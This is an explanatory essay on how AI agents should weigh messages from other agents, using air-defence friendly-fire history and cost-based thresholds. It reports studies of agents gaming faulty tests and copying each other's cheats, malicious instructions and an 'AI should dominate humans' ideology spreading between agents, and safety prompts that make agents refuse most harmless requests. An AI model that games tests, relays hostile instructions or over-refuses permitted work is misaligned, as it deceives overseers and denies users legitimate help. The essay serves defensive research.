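Commanders rarely have enough defences for everything they want to protect, so they rank their assets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) describes two lists. The critical asset list covers what matters most in each phase of an operation, and the defended asset list covers the items on it that get air and missile defences. Planners rank assets by criticality (how much the mission depends on them), vulnerability and threat. Vulnerability includes how dispersed an asset is and how quickly the force could repair or replace it. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025)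 describes commanders still using both lists to assign defences.

Criticality and vulnerability correspond roughly to the value exposed, the share lost and the share beyond recovery. Threat is the chance that an enemy will attack the asset, so in the threshold formula it belongs in the probability that an input is hostile. Someone who raises the loss assigned to a false acceptance because attacks are common, and also feeds the higher base rate into the classifier's score, counts the same danger twice.

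The Joint Chiefs also describe a case where the harm from false acceptance is so great that it outweighs the danger to friendly forces. If many enemy aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction, a commander may have to accept less certain identification and a higher risk of friendly fire to stop every attacker.

### A hundred records in one place or in a hundred

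To see the effect of dispersal, suppose a company can give 100 customer records to one agent or give one record to each of 100 agents. An attacker sends a hostile request to every agent. Each agent has a false acceptance rate of 5%, and an agent that accepts the request gives away every record it holds.

| | One agent with 100 records | 100 agents that fail independently | 100 agents that fail together |
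|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of records lost | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of losing at least one | 5% | 99.4% | 5% |
| Chance of losing more than ten | 5% | About 1% | 5% |
| Chance of losing all 100 | 5% | Practically zero | 5% |

Dispersal leaves the average loss here unchanged, but it replaces a small chance of disaster with the near certainty of a small loss. This helps if the company could survive the theft of five records but not of 100. The company gains nothing if each stolen record adds the same harm no matter how many others the thief has.

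Dispersal also changes the right threshold. Say a stolen record costs $1,000 and a refused honest request costs $10. The single agent risks $100,000 on each request, so its ratio is 10,000 and its threshold is 0.01%. An agent with one record has a ratio of 100 and a threshold of 1%. If the company adopts the higher threshold, its agents will refuse fewer honest customers but lose more records on average than the table shows, which offsets part of the benefit of dispersal.

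All of this depends on the agents failing independently. The last column describes 100 agents that run the same model behind the same classifier, so a message that fools one fools them all. They are no safer than the single agent, and they may be less safe, because an attacker can practise on them. If each wording has a 5% chance of working, an attacker who tries 20 wordings, each on a different agent, has a 64% chance of finding one that works and can then use it on the others. The agents could prevent some of this by reporting suspicious messages to each other.

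Real agents probably fall between the last two columns. Even if only one failure in ten has a shared cause, the chance of losing all 100 records to the same message is about 0.5%, a tenth of the single agent's risk but far more than independent agents would face. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) centers on a related hypothesis, that a shared resource can expose otherwise independent agents to one rare fault.

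Keeping failures independent costs money. The Air Force advises commanders of widely dispersed bases not to assume that joint defences will be available, so they may need short-range defences of their own. A company that wants its 100 agents to fail independently likewise needs 100 different checks. The cheapest approach is to copy one check 100 times, but the copies share the same flaws, so the agents fail together again.

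### How far one error travels

Spread also means how far an error travels after an agent makes it. The purchasing agent's false account number may reach a payments agent, which passes it to a forecasting agent, and so on. Epidemiologists describe such a process with a reproduction number, R. *Local Reproduction Numbers for Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Epidemic Processes* (2026) defines the basic version as the average number of new infections that one infectious person causes when everyone in the group is susceptible.

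If each misled agent misleads R others on average, the first error leads to R more, those lead to R², and the total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R), if R is below 1

At R = 0.5 the total is 2 misled agents, and at R = 0.9 it is 10. The sister company in the example above doubled the loss, as an R of 0.5 would. If every misled agent does as much damage as the first, the cost ratio is multiplied by the number of misled agents. At R = 0.5 the original ratio of 100 becomes 200, and the threshold falls from 1% to 0.5%. At R = 0.9 the ratio becomes 1,000, and the threshold falls to 0.1%.

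When R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. In practice the spread stops when there are no agents left to mislead, so the number misled depends on the size of the network, and it is sensible to assume that the error could reach most of it. When R is just below 1, the total is very sensitive to its exact value. An R of 0.8 means 5 misled agents and an R of 0.95 means 20, so a modest error in measuring R can make the threshold wrong by a factor of four.

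R depends on how persuasive the error is and how many agents encounter it. As a rule of thumb, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mind Viruses* that an error with a chance p of taking hold at each meeting between two agents tends to spread exponentially once each agent meets more than 1/p others. If p is 10%, each agent would have to meet more than ten others. This is why *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* treats R as something to estimate for each deployment. A benchmark that measures how often one agent misleads another gives p but not the number of meetings, and repeated contacts or shared causes of failure also change the result.

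An average R can hide the danger from agents that have far more readers than others. In the networks of AI agents in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a few agents did most of the spreading. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others directly, and each was the most-read agent in its run. Suppose a widely read agent misleads 16 others, and the error spreads from each of them at an ordinary R of 0.5, meaning that each misled agent misleads 0.5 others on average. The total is 1 + 16 × 2, or 33 misled agents, compared with 2 for an error that starts at an ordinary agent. The widely read agent should therefore have a much lower threshold than the rest.

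The other danger is feedback between groups. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an invented example of networked agents and more isolated agents that use some of the networked agents' output. Each compromised networked agent compromises 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. Each compromised isolated agent compromises 0.45 other isolated agents and 0.55 networked ones. R is below 1 within each group, so an auditor checking each group separately would pass both.

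But the error can also leave the networked group and come back. The 0.40 isolated agents grow to 0.40 / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.73, as the error spreads among them. They in turn compromise 0.73 × 0.55, or 0.40, networked agents. Added to the original 0.75, that makes 1.15 new networked agents for each old one, and the error keeps spreading. (The paper's own measure, which averages over both groups, comes to 1.092 and leads to the same conclusion.)

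### Copied cheating in teams of agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how misconduct by one agent affects others that can see it. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit its correct code anyway or report the fault, while a cheating agent made the faulty test pass. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using GPT-5.6 Luna.

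Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In other experiments, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code, which was automatically labelled as accepted if it passed the tests. The share of agents that cheated was 4% when the record held only honest work and 94% when it held an accepted cheat. The automatic check had falsely accepted a cheat, and most of the damage came from the agents that later read about it.

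The effect varied by model. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 44% cheated without an accepted cheat in the record and 96% cheated with one. The share rose from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, while GPT-5.6 Terra started at 17% and reached 58%. Even Terra's increase of 41 percentage points, the smallest of the three, would give an R above 1 if three agents that had not yet seen a cheat read each record. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times, so its R in the same team would be zero.

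In an experiment by Vaid, rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway. An agent that refuses a suspicious message should therefore keep it as evidence somewhere other agents will not read it as an example, although Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help. Warnings helped if they came before the record marked a cheat as accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted.

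Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to 12% instead. Across the experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

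Not all of this cheating was copied. Only six agents in each network could see the planted cheat at first, but 11% of the roughly 190 agents that were not planted, or about 21, cheated. Vaid acknowledges that some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and found in a separate experiment that watching honest teammates fail the test was enough to make 14% of agents cheat. The task also mattered, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

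These experiments measure copied cheating, not attacks. Nobody was trying to deceive the agents, and copying the cheat let them pass a test that honest code could not pass. Agents get no such benefit from accepting a false account number. Vaid's percentages are therefore not suitable as estimates of R when pricing an attack on a payments system, but they are a good reason to measure R with several agents instead of one.

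Papadopoulos and colleagues tested something closer to an attack. They gave one agent in a team of six an ideology and instructions to spread it, using prompts they had optimized for contagiousness. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea that AI should dominate humans took hold in Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not in GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ideologies also spread much less when the agent promoting them could reach the team only through one other agent. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune, and the researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

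### When honest work has to pass many checks

Even if one warning gives near immunity, putting warnings and strict checks everywhere can stop many honest jobs, because false rejections add up. Suppose a job passes through 50 agents and each refuses 1% of honest work. Together, the checks would stop about 39% of honest jobs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). For 95% of honest jobs to finish, each agent could refuse only about 0.1%. At the purchasing agent's 2% threshold, where it refuses 10% of honest requests, five handoffs in a row would stop 41%.

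A false rejection also wastes more work the later it happens in the chain. If the fiftieth agent wrongly refuses a job, the work of the previous 49 is wasted. This is a reason to put strict checks near the start, where a refusal wastes little work and stops a hostile input before it reaches other agents.

The 39% figure assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent. If all 50 run the same check on the same unchanged file, a job that passes once will pass every time, and the chain stops only 1% of honest jobs. But a hostile file that gets past the first agent will also get past the other 49, so the later checks add almost no protection.

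### The price of making agents suspicious

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both errors in the same kind of system. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven AI agents and sent one agent a malicious instruction designed to cause an explosion. The agents often passed the instruction on in their own words, and almost a quarter of the runs without any defence ended in an explosion.

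The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One added safety instructions to each agent's prompt, and the other, called a vaccine, gave each agent a false memory of having correctly handled a different malicious message. Each kind had a passive version that taught agents to refuse and an active version that also taught them to alert others. The researchers also gave agents unusual but harmless requests to see whether the defences made them less cooperative. The averages cover five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

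| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions generally made the laboratory safer, but they also made the agents much less useful. With active safety instructions, the share of harmless requests that one version of GPT-4o accepted fell from 92% to 17%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the instructions made explosions more common.

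Suppose one unusual request in 100 is an attack. Over 10,000 requests, passive instructions would prevent about 10 explosions and lead agents to refuse about 3,400 more harmless requests, so the instructions are worth using if an explosion is more than about 330 times as bad as a refused request. Any real laboratory would accept that many refusals to prevent an explosion, but it would have no reason to, because the active vaccine prevented more explosions and had no measurable effect on cooperation.

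"Security tax" has since become a general term. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses it for the tradeoff in which stronger controls reduce harm but make collaboration less efficient. But the original data show this tradeoff only for the instructions. In ROC terms, the vaccines moved the agents to a better curve, while the instructions made them safer mostly by making them refuse more of everything.

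The models are now old, and the tests used only one kind of sabotage and 12 malicious prompts. Accepting odd requests is also a rough measure of cooperation, as the researchers point out. A vaccine that works on GPT-4o may do nothing for a current model, so the method is more useful today than the numbers. Anyone testing a defence can send the same agents both attacks and strange but honest requests, and report the results for each.

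### An official method for identity checks

*Digital Identity Risk Management*, part of a set of guidelines that NIST finalised in July 2025, already ties the strength of identity checks to the harm an error could do. An organisation that follows it starts by describing its online service and everyone the service could affect, including people who never use it. For each group of users, it then rates the harm an impostor could do with that group's permissions as low, moderate or high.

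The rating determines an initial assurance level from 1 to 3, which sets how strictly the service must verify identities. For the check on who a person really is, level 1 suits services where users see limited personal information and cannot commit fraud directly. Level 2 suits services where they can change financial details, and NIST's example is the account that receives a direct deposit. Level 3 is for administrators and people who can reach large sets of sensitive data. The levels therefore reflect both how much value is exposed and how concentrated it is. NIST also advises organisations to consider how many people a transaction affects.

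The organisation considers the harm that the checks might cause, for example to privacy or to customers' experience of the service, only after it has chosen a level. NIST calls this step tailoring, and it can lead to a different level or different controls. The threshold formula includes both errors from the start, whereas in NIST's process the harm from a false acceptance sets the initial level and the harm from a false rejection can only adjust it, so an organisation that rushes the tailoring will probably end up with checks that are too strict.

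Three levels are also too coarse to separate the $40,000 account change from the $5 million one, since both fit level 2. NIST allows organisations to define finer levels and encourages them to write down thresholds for each level of harm, so a manufacturer could set its own limits in dollars. NIST also suggests splitting a service so that less sensitive functions need less assurance. The purchasing agent could then accept $50 orders on weak evidence of identity and require much stronger evidence for any change of bank account.

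The manufacturer itself would have to adapt the method, because NIST's guidelines cover people and do not explicitly address machines that authenticate to each other. The rating of harm carries over easily, since a diverted payment costs the same whether a person or a program asked for it, but the checks on identity documents do not.

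## How air defence treats an aircraft it cannot identify

Since the Second World War, armed forces have had equipment that lets machines authenticate to each other, called identification friend or foe (IFF). Radar shows an operator that an aircraft is there but not whose it is, so IFF sends the aircraft a coded signal and checks the reply. The operator then faces the same choice as the purchasing agent, but a mistake in either direction does much more harm.

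### What a reply proves and what silence proves

*Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, another chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 study, explains the Mark XII, the system that US aircraft and ships used at the time. The operator's equipment sends a radio question from an antenna that points the same way as the radar. A transponder on the aircraft, a radio that answers automatically, replies on a second frequency, and the reply appears on the radar screen. If the question went out in all directions, the operator would learn only that a friend was somewhere in range.

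In the older modes, the question is a pair of pulses, and the transponder identifies it by the gap between them. The reply has 12 slots, each with or without a pulse, which gives 4,096 possible answers, enough to tell one aircraft from another. Civil air traffic control also uses one of these modes. But anyone with the right radio can copy an unencrypted answer, so engineers added an encrypted mode, Mode 4. Its question includes up to 32 pulses of code, and the transponder ignores any question whose code is wrong. An enemy needs a valid question to trick friendly aircraft into revealing themselves and a valid reply to pose as one.

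An enemy can still record a genuine question or reply and send it again, so forces have to change the codes often. The Mark XV, the planned successor to the Mark XII, would have changed them about once a second, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 1990 because of its cost and complexity. In 1993, crews using the Mark XII were still loading printed keys by hand. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, some air defence units in Europe complained that handling the secret keys was so tedious that it interfered with training. Several pilots said they had switched off their transponders over Vietnam because they feared the replies would reveal their position.

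A friendly aircraft may fail to reply because its transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with yesterday's key, or because the aircraft belongs to an ally that never had the equipment. An enemy can reply correctly only by copying, guessing or stealing the codes. A correct reply is therefore good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence shows only that it is unknown.

Suppose 95% of friendly aircraft reply correctly, and one enemy in 1,000 does. A friend is then 950 times as likely as an enemy to reply correctly, but an enemy is only about 20 times as likely as a friend to stay silent. If half of the aircraft in the sky are hostile, a silent one is 95% likely to be an enemy. If one in 1,000 is hostile, the likelihood falls to 2%, and shooting at a silent aircraft would almost certainly kill friends or bystanders.

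### When refusing means shooting

An air defence crew accepts an aircraft by letting it pass and rejects it by shooting at it. Either choice can kill people if it is wrong, and the crew cannot undo it. In most computer security, refusal is the cautious choice, because a user whose correct password is rejected can try again. A missile crew that does nothing lets the aircraft through, whereas a purchasing agent refuses a request by doing nothing.

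The crew can hold fire and keep watching, which is a form of review, but the aircraft gets closer in the meantime. *Avoiding Fratricide* includes a Defense Department diagram in which a shooter who feels safe waits until the target is almost certainly an enemy, while one who feels in grave danger fires unless the target is almost certainly a friend.

In tank training exercises, crews mistakenly attacked friendly forces less often as range shortened and targets became easier to recognise, but such mistakes became common again at very short range, where the fighting was confused. Air defence gunners who had just come under simulated attack were also more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, though nobody had taught them to.

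Some of this reasoning is sound. A recent attack does make another more likely, and a crew in danger has more to lose by waiting. But a frightened crew is in a poor position to judge how far to move its threshold, so commanders decide as much as they can beforehand.

### Deciding in advance how to treat an unknown

Rules of engagement are orders that set when forces may fire, including whether to presume an ambiguous target is friendly or hostile. An aircraft carrier's defenders presume an unidentified aircraft is hostile, whereas fighter pilots defending a large area usually presume it is friendly.

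The presumption also determines which check is most useful. The carrier's defenders suspect every unknown aircraft, so they need a check that can clear friends, such as IFF. IFF does much less for pilots who presume that an unknown aircraft is friendly. They need positive evidence of an enemy, such as its radio signals, the way its engine blades alter a radar echo, or a radar track that starts at an enemy airfield. *Avoiding Fratricide* notes that without such evidence, these pilots would never shoot at anything.

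Commanders can adjust the presumption with weapons control orders, which Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight* defines roughly as follows:

| Order | Crews may fire at | What happens to an unidentified aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Any target not positively identified as friendly | Crews may shoot it down |
| Weapons tight | Only targets confirmed as hostile | It passes |
| Weapons hold | Only targets attacking them, or targets named in a formal order | It passes, and so may a known enemy |

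"Free" requires the least suspicion before firing and "hold" the most. A commander can set one order for a strip of airspace that no friendly aircraft should enter and another for the airspace around a busy airfield, and can change either as the battle develops. The U.S. Air Force describes weapons control status as one of three tools that an air defence commander can delegate to lower levels.

The 1991 Gulf War shows the benefit and the drawback of a "hold" order. American Patriot missile batteries were on permanent hold against aircraft, and *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* reports that ground-based defences shot down no friendly aircraft, even though many strayed into areas the Army was defending. But Patriot contributed almost nothing to the defence against enemy aircraft. The coalition could accept this because it dominated the war, but the same order could have been disastrous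 against a strong air force.

Forces also identify aircraft by procedure. Planners assign routes, altitudes, headings and times, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow crews to presume that an aircraft is friendly while it follows them. If it deviates and nothing else identifies it, crews may presume that it is hostile. This works even when a transponder is broken, but every pilot must know the current rules and be able to follow them. An enemy can also learn the rules by tracking friendly aircraft, so planners who leave safe corridors through a missile zone have to move them frequently.

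Another procedure is for crews to identify one aircraft in a formation and give the others the same identity. This is usually right, but a friendly fighter chasing an enemy can look like part of the enemy's formation.

The last part of the doctrine covers who decides to fire. Under centralised control, a missile unit must ask a higher headquarters for permission to fire at each target. This is the normal arrangement for aircraft because it makes friendly fire less likely. Under decentralised control, headquarters watches and steps in only when necessary, so the unit can fire sooner. A unit that has lost all communications follows the last orders it received. Crews always keep the right to defend themselves, so a crew that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an incoming missile can shoot it down even under the strictest orders.

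### Why the best number of friendly-fire deaths isn't zero

Stricter rules for firing reduce friendly fire but let more enemies through. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993) shows the combined effect as a curve of total losses, which first fall and then rise as the rules become stricter. Making the rules as strict as possible would therefore be a mistake, even if it minimized friendly fire.

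The original curve has no numbers. These are invented:

| Measures against friendly fire | Deaths from friendly fire | Deaths from enemy fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Moderate | 12 | 44 | 56 |
| Strict | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Very strict | 2 | 80 | 82 |

Moving from moderate to strict measures saves seven people from friendly fire but loses 11 more to the enemy. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore considers completely eliminating friendly fire an unrealistic and "probably even counterproductive" goal. After the 1991 war, some critics alleged that overly strict identification rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down an American jet. The Defense Department wasn't certain what had happened but believed a surface-to-air missile had hit the jet.

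The lowest point of the curve depends on how a commander weighs friendly-fire deaths against deaths caused by the enemy. The Office thought friendly fire damages morale more than an equal loss to the enemy. If each friendly-fire death in the table counts as two, the moderate measures score 68 and the strict ones 65, so the strict ones become the better choice. Better identification lowers the whole curve, just as a better check gives the purchasing agent a better ROC curve.

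The share of losses due to friendly fire is a poor guide to the right setting. Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 war, or 24%. The share was so high partly because the enemy killed so few Americans. Similarly, if the number of attacks on an AI agent falls, false rejections could make up a larger share of the remaining harm even if there are no more of them than before.

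### USS Stark and USS Vincennes

The crews of two American warships made opposite errors in the Persian Gulf within 14 months. On the night of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet approached the frigate USS Stark. The crew tracked the jet and asked its pilot by radio to identify himself, but did not fire. The jet launched two Exocet missiles, which hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. Iraq was not an enemy of the United States, and Iraqi jets often flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, so this approach did not seem unusual. The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the rules of engagement had allowed the captain to defend the ship and faulted him for failing to do so.

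On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military and civil aircraft shared. The Vincennes sent radio warnings, got no answer and fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's recordings showed a climbing aircraft giving a civilian IFF reply, but crew members had reported a descending F-14 fighter. One operator had seen a military reply, which may have come from another aircraft at the airport. The investigators thought stress and expectation had probably distorted how the crew read the data. The climb and the civilian reply were both evidence that the aircraft was an airliner, though the reply was not conclusive because military transponders can send the same mode.

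The endorsement of Fogarty's report by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, officially links the two cases. Crowe wrote that commanders had received revised rules after the attack on the Stark, and that these stressed they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. The first error therefore pushed the official presumption towards firing.

It is harder to say how much this contributed to the second error. According to Sharp, the old rules had already allowed a ship to defend itself, so the revision changed the emphasis more than the captain's authority. Fogarty's investigators traced the decision to fire mainly to false reports during a gun battle. If an enemy fighter had been diving at the Vincennes, the captain could probably have justified firing under either set of rules. He may well have been thinking of the deaths on the Stark, but the inquiry did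 not establish that they caused the shootdown.

### Patriot in Iraq in 2003

Human-factors specialists discussed the Vincennes case widely, but in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) found no mention of it in the Army's assessments of how people would operate the Patriot missile system. Patriot combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers, and it can run largely automatically. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main job was to shoot down ballistic missiles.

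The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting. Patriot batteries fired at all nine, hit eight and probably hit the ninth. But they also shot down two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. Patriot's software had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar.

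Hawley gives an error rate of 18%, because two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units were against friendly aircraft. The false rejection rate is instead the share of friendly sorties that Patriot units shot down. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so that rate was about 0.005%, or one in 20,500.

The difference comes from the base rate. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and about 60 Patriot units were watching them. The Defense Science Board estimated that this created millions of possible encounters between a unit and a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen. The Board also noted that Patriot's automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles while coalition aircraft made only 4,100 flights, the expected loss at the same false rejection rate would have been 0.2 aircraft, and only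 about 0.02% of engagements would have been mistakes.

The formula for evidence shows how far the setting should have moved. Suppose letting a missile through is ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. If half of the objects on the radar are enemy missiles, a crew should fire unless the evidence favours a friend by at least 10 to 1. If there are nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights, the crew should fire only if the evidence favours a missile by at least 456 to 1.

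*Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* had warned of this problem ten years earlier. It said that identification methods that mistook a few percent of targets might be tolerable in a war for survival against the Soviet bloc, but that in a smaller war, with mostly friendly aircraft in the sky, the same methods could kill as many friends as the enemy did.

### How a Tornado came to look like a missile

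The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot crew mistook a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. As it began to descend, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer, so the crew fired in self-defence. According to McCarthy's *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems* (2013), the Tornado's crew had completed their checks and noted that the IFF switches were in the right position.

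The switches were set correctly, but the equipment had a fault. The inquiry thought that the power supply had most likely failed, and found that some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. There was no firm evidence that the Tornado had responded to any IFF signal during the mission. The RAF had a procedure for returning with a broken transponder, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the fault.

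The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, so it had no second way to get an answer. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The crew therefore knew little about what else was flying nearby.

Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also too broad. The programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide, and the inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose silence favours a missile by 20 to 1, as in the earlier example, and the criteria match every missile but also one in ten friendly aircraft coming in to land. If the two are independent, together they favour a missile by 200 to 1,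 well short of the 456 to 1 needed to justify firing. Criteria that matched only one friendly aircraft in 100 would raise this to 2,000 to 1, which is enough, and only a tenth as many friendly aircraft would meet them.

Even this favours the battery, because all nine enemy missiles in the count were ballistic missiles. Anti-radiation missiles were rarer, so the battery should have required even stronger evidence to identify one.

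The crew could have gained evidence by waiting. The Ministry of Defence says that they had about a minute to decide and that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. In either case, the crew had learned to fire early. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that no single cause was to blame. Caplin (2004) listed the failed IFF among several contributing factors.

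### Why the crews trusted the machine

The operators in the control station were supposed to catch such errors. Hawley found that earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify targets, but that software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem and operators had not learned about it in training. The culture around Patriot encouraged them to react quickly and trust the system "without question". Their training concentrated on routine drills and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms.

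The Defense Science Board found that IFF Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and wondered why nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The other air defence systems also shared much less information than people assumed. A Patriot crew could therefore be almost alone on the battlefield, with no independent way to check whether a track labelled as a missile on their screen really was one.

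The Board recommended giving operators more control. This makes sense when most aircraft are friendly, but how well it works depends on what the operators know. In 2006, the Army tested new Patriot software together with a new control centre meant to give crews a better picture of the airspace. Hawley, whose team observed the test, reports that simulated friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still far too common. The crews had again not been trained well enough, so the test could not show how much the new control centre would help a well-trained crew.

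### Shootdowns from 2024 to 2026

Friendly fire has continued despite newer equipment. In late 2024, a US Navy cruiser shot down a Navy Super Hornet fighter. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait. According to SlashGear's *This American Fighter Jet Has Never Lost An In-Air Battle*, US Central Command confirmed that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that all six crew members had survived. Iranian drones were in Kuwaiti airspace at the time. Press reports said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired on all three jets, but that was not an official finding.

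*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação Epic Fury* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congressional Research Service data also list the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

The latest case is an F-16 whose pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports Central Command's preliminary conclusion that another US aircraft had targeted it incorrectly. Iran had just launched several drones and missiles towards ships and American forces in the area. The pilot is in good condition, and a full investigation is under way. (The Pentagon has also announced that it will replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".)

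As in 2003, crews in these cases were looking for a few hostile objects among many friendly aircraft, but the causes may have been different. The accounts do not establish whether IFF failed, which weapons control orders applied or what the shooters saw. Any of these could have been the main cause, and each would call for a different remedy.

### What carries over to software agents

For an agent, a failed identity check is weak evidence of hostility when most senders are honest. An honest supplier whose digital certificate has expired will fail the check, as the Tornado did. The RAF responded by recommending that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that a cockpit warning come on whenever the equipment fails. A company can likewise test its partners' signatures before an urgent payment depends on them, and its agent can tell a sender when a signature has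 failed. An honest supplier can then fix the problem or use a fallback that both companies have agreed on, such as a call to the number on file.

The Patriot case also matters to anyone who tunes a classifier on test data. Such data often contain a far higher share of attacks than the agent will meet in use, because a developer needs many attacks to measure how many the classifier catches. If half of the test messages are hostile and the developer picks the threshold that makes the fewest errors on them, the agent will treat too many harmless messages as hostile, like a Patriot battery set for a heavy missile attack when most aircraft nearby are friendly. The developer should adjust the threshold for the real base rate of attacks and check whether the test attacks resemble those the agent is likely to face.

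Exceptions to a trust threshold need as much care as the threshold itself. A company might require strong evidence before its agent refuses a supplier's request, but also let the agent cut off any supplier immediately if it suspects a break-in. A false alarm could then lead the agent to cut off a supplier without that evidence, just as the Patriot crew's right of self-defence bypassed the usual caution about aircraft.

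The comparison is weaker in other respects, because an agent's refusal rarely kills anyone and the agent can usually reverse it. The purchasing agent can refuse a request on Monday, make a phone call and accept the request on Tuesday, so it needs much less evidence to refuse than a missile crew needs to fire. An agent that controls hospital equipment or a power grid may need more evidence, because its refusal can also do immediate harm.

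Confirming identity is also less useful to an AI agent than to an air defence crew. A pilot who proves to be on the same side is very unlikely to bomb the base, so knowing who is in the aircraft is nearly enough to predict what it will do. But a supplier's genuine agent can pass on a false account number without detecting the error, and a valid signature would make the request more convincing.

Finally, an air force that tests a defence by flying at it may lose an aircraft and its crew each time, whereas a thief can send a purchasing agent 10,000 different messages for almost nothing and learn from every refusal. The base rate of attacks can therefore change overnight, and error rates measured against last year's attacks can go out of date much faster than a catalogue of enemy aircraft.

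## What an AI agent should assume about a message from another agent

Many messages reach an AI agent with little evidence for or against them, so its owner has to decide in advance how it should treat them, much as air defence commanders decide how crews should treat an unidentified aircraft before one appears on the radar. Suppose the manufacturer also runs an inventory agent, which tracks stock and reads suppliers' emails. It tells the purchasing agent that a steel supplier has a new bank account, that finance has approved the change and that Friday's payment should go there. The wording is ordinary and the message really does come from the inventory agent. A classifier therefore has almost no evidence to use, and the outcome depends mainly on what the purchasing agent assumes about other agents.

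### Obey, take note or ask for proof

The simplest presumption, that agents inside the same system can give each other orders, exposes the purchasing agent to outsiders. The inventory agent reads email from strangers, so anyone who can write to it can try to give the purchasing agent orders through it. The benefit is speed, since the purchasing agent would change the account at once and never delay a legitimate request from another agent.

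A second option is to treat every agent's message as information, not as an order. The purchasing agent then starts from what its principal asked for and considers whether the message is relevant to it. The accounts staff told it to pay invoices on time, but nobody told it to change accounts based on another agent's claim, so it would note the claim and leave the account unchanged. If finance had approved the change, this would be a false rejection.

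This presumption stops false orders better than it stops false reports. Suppose the staff have told the purchasing agent to keep drill bits in stock, and the inventory agent reports that there are none. The purchasing agent will buy more without a further order, so whoever can falsify the stock report can still control the purchase.

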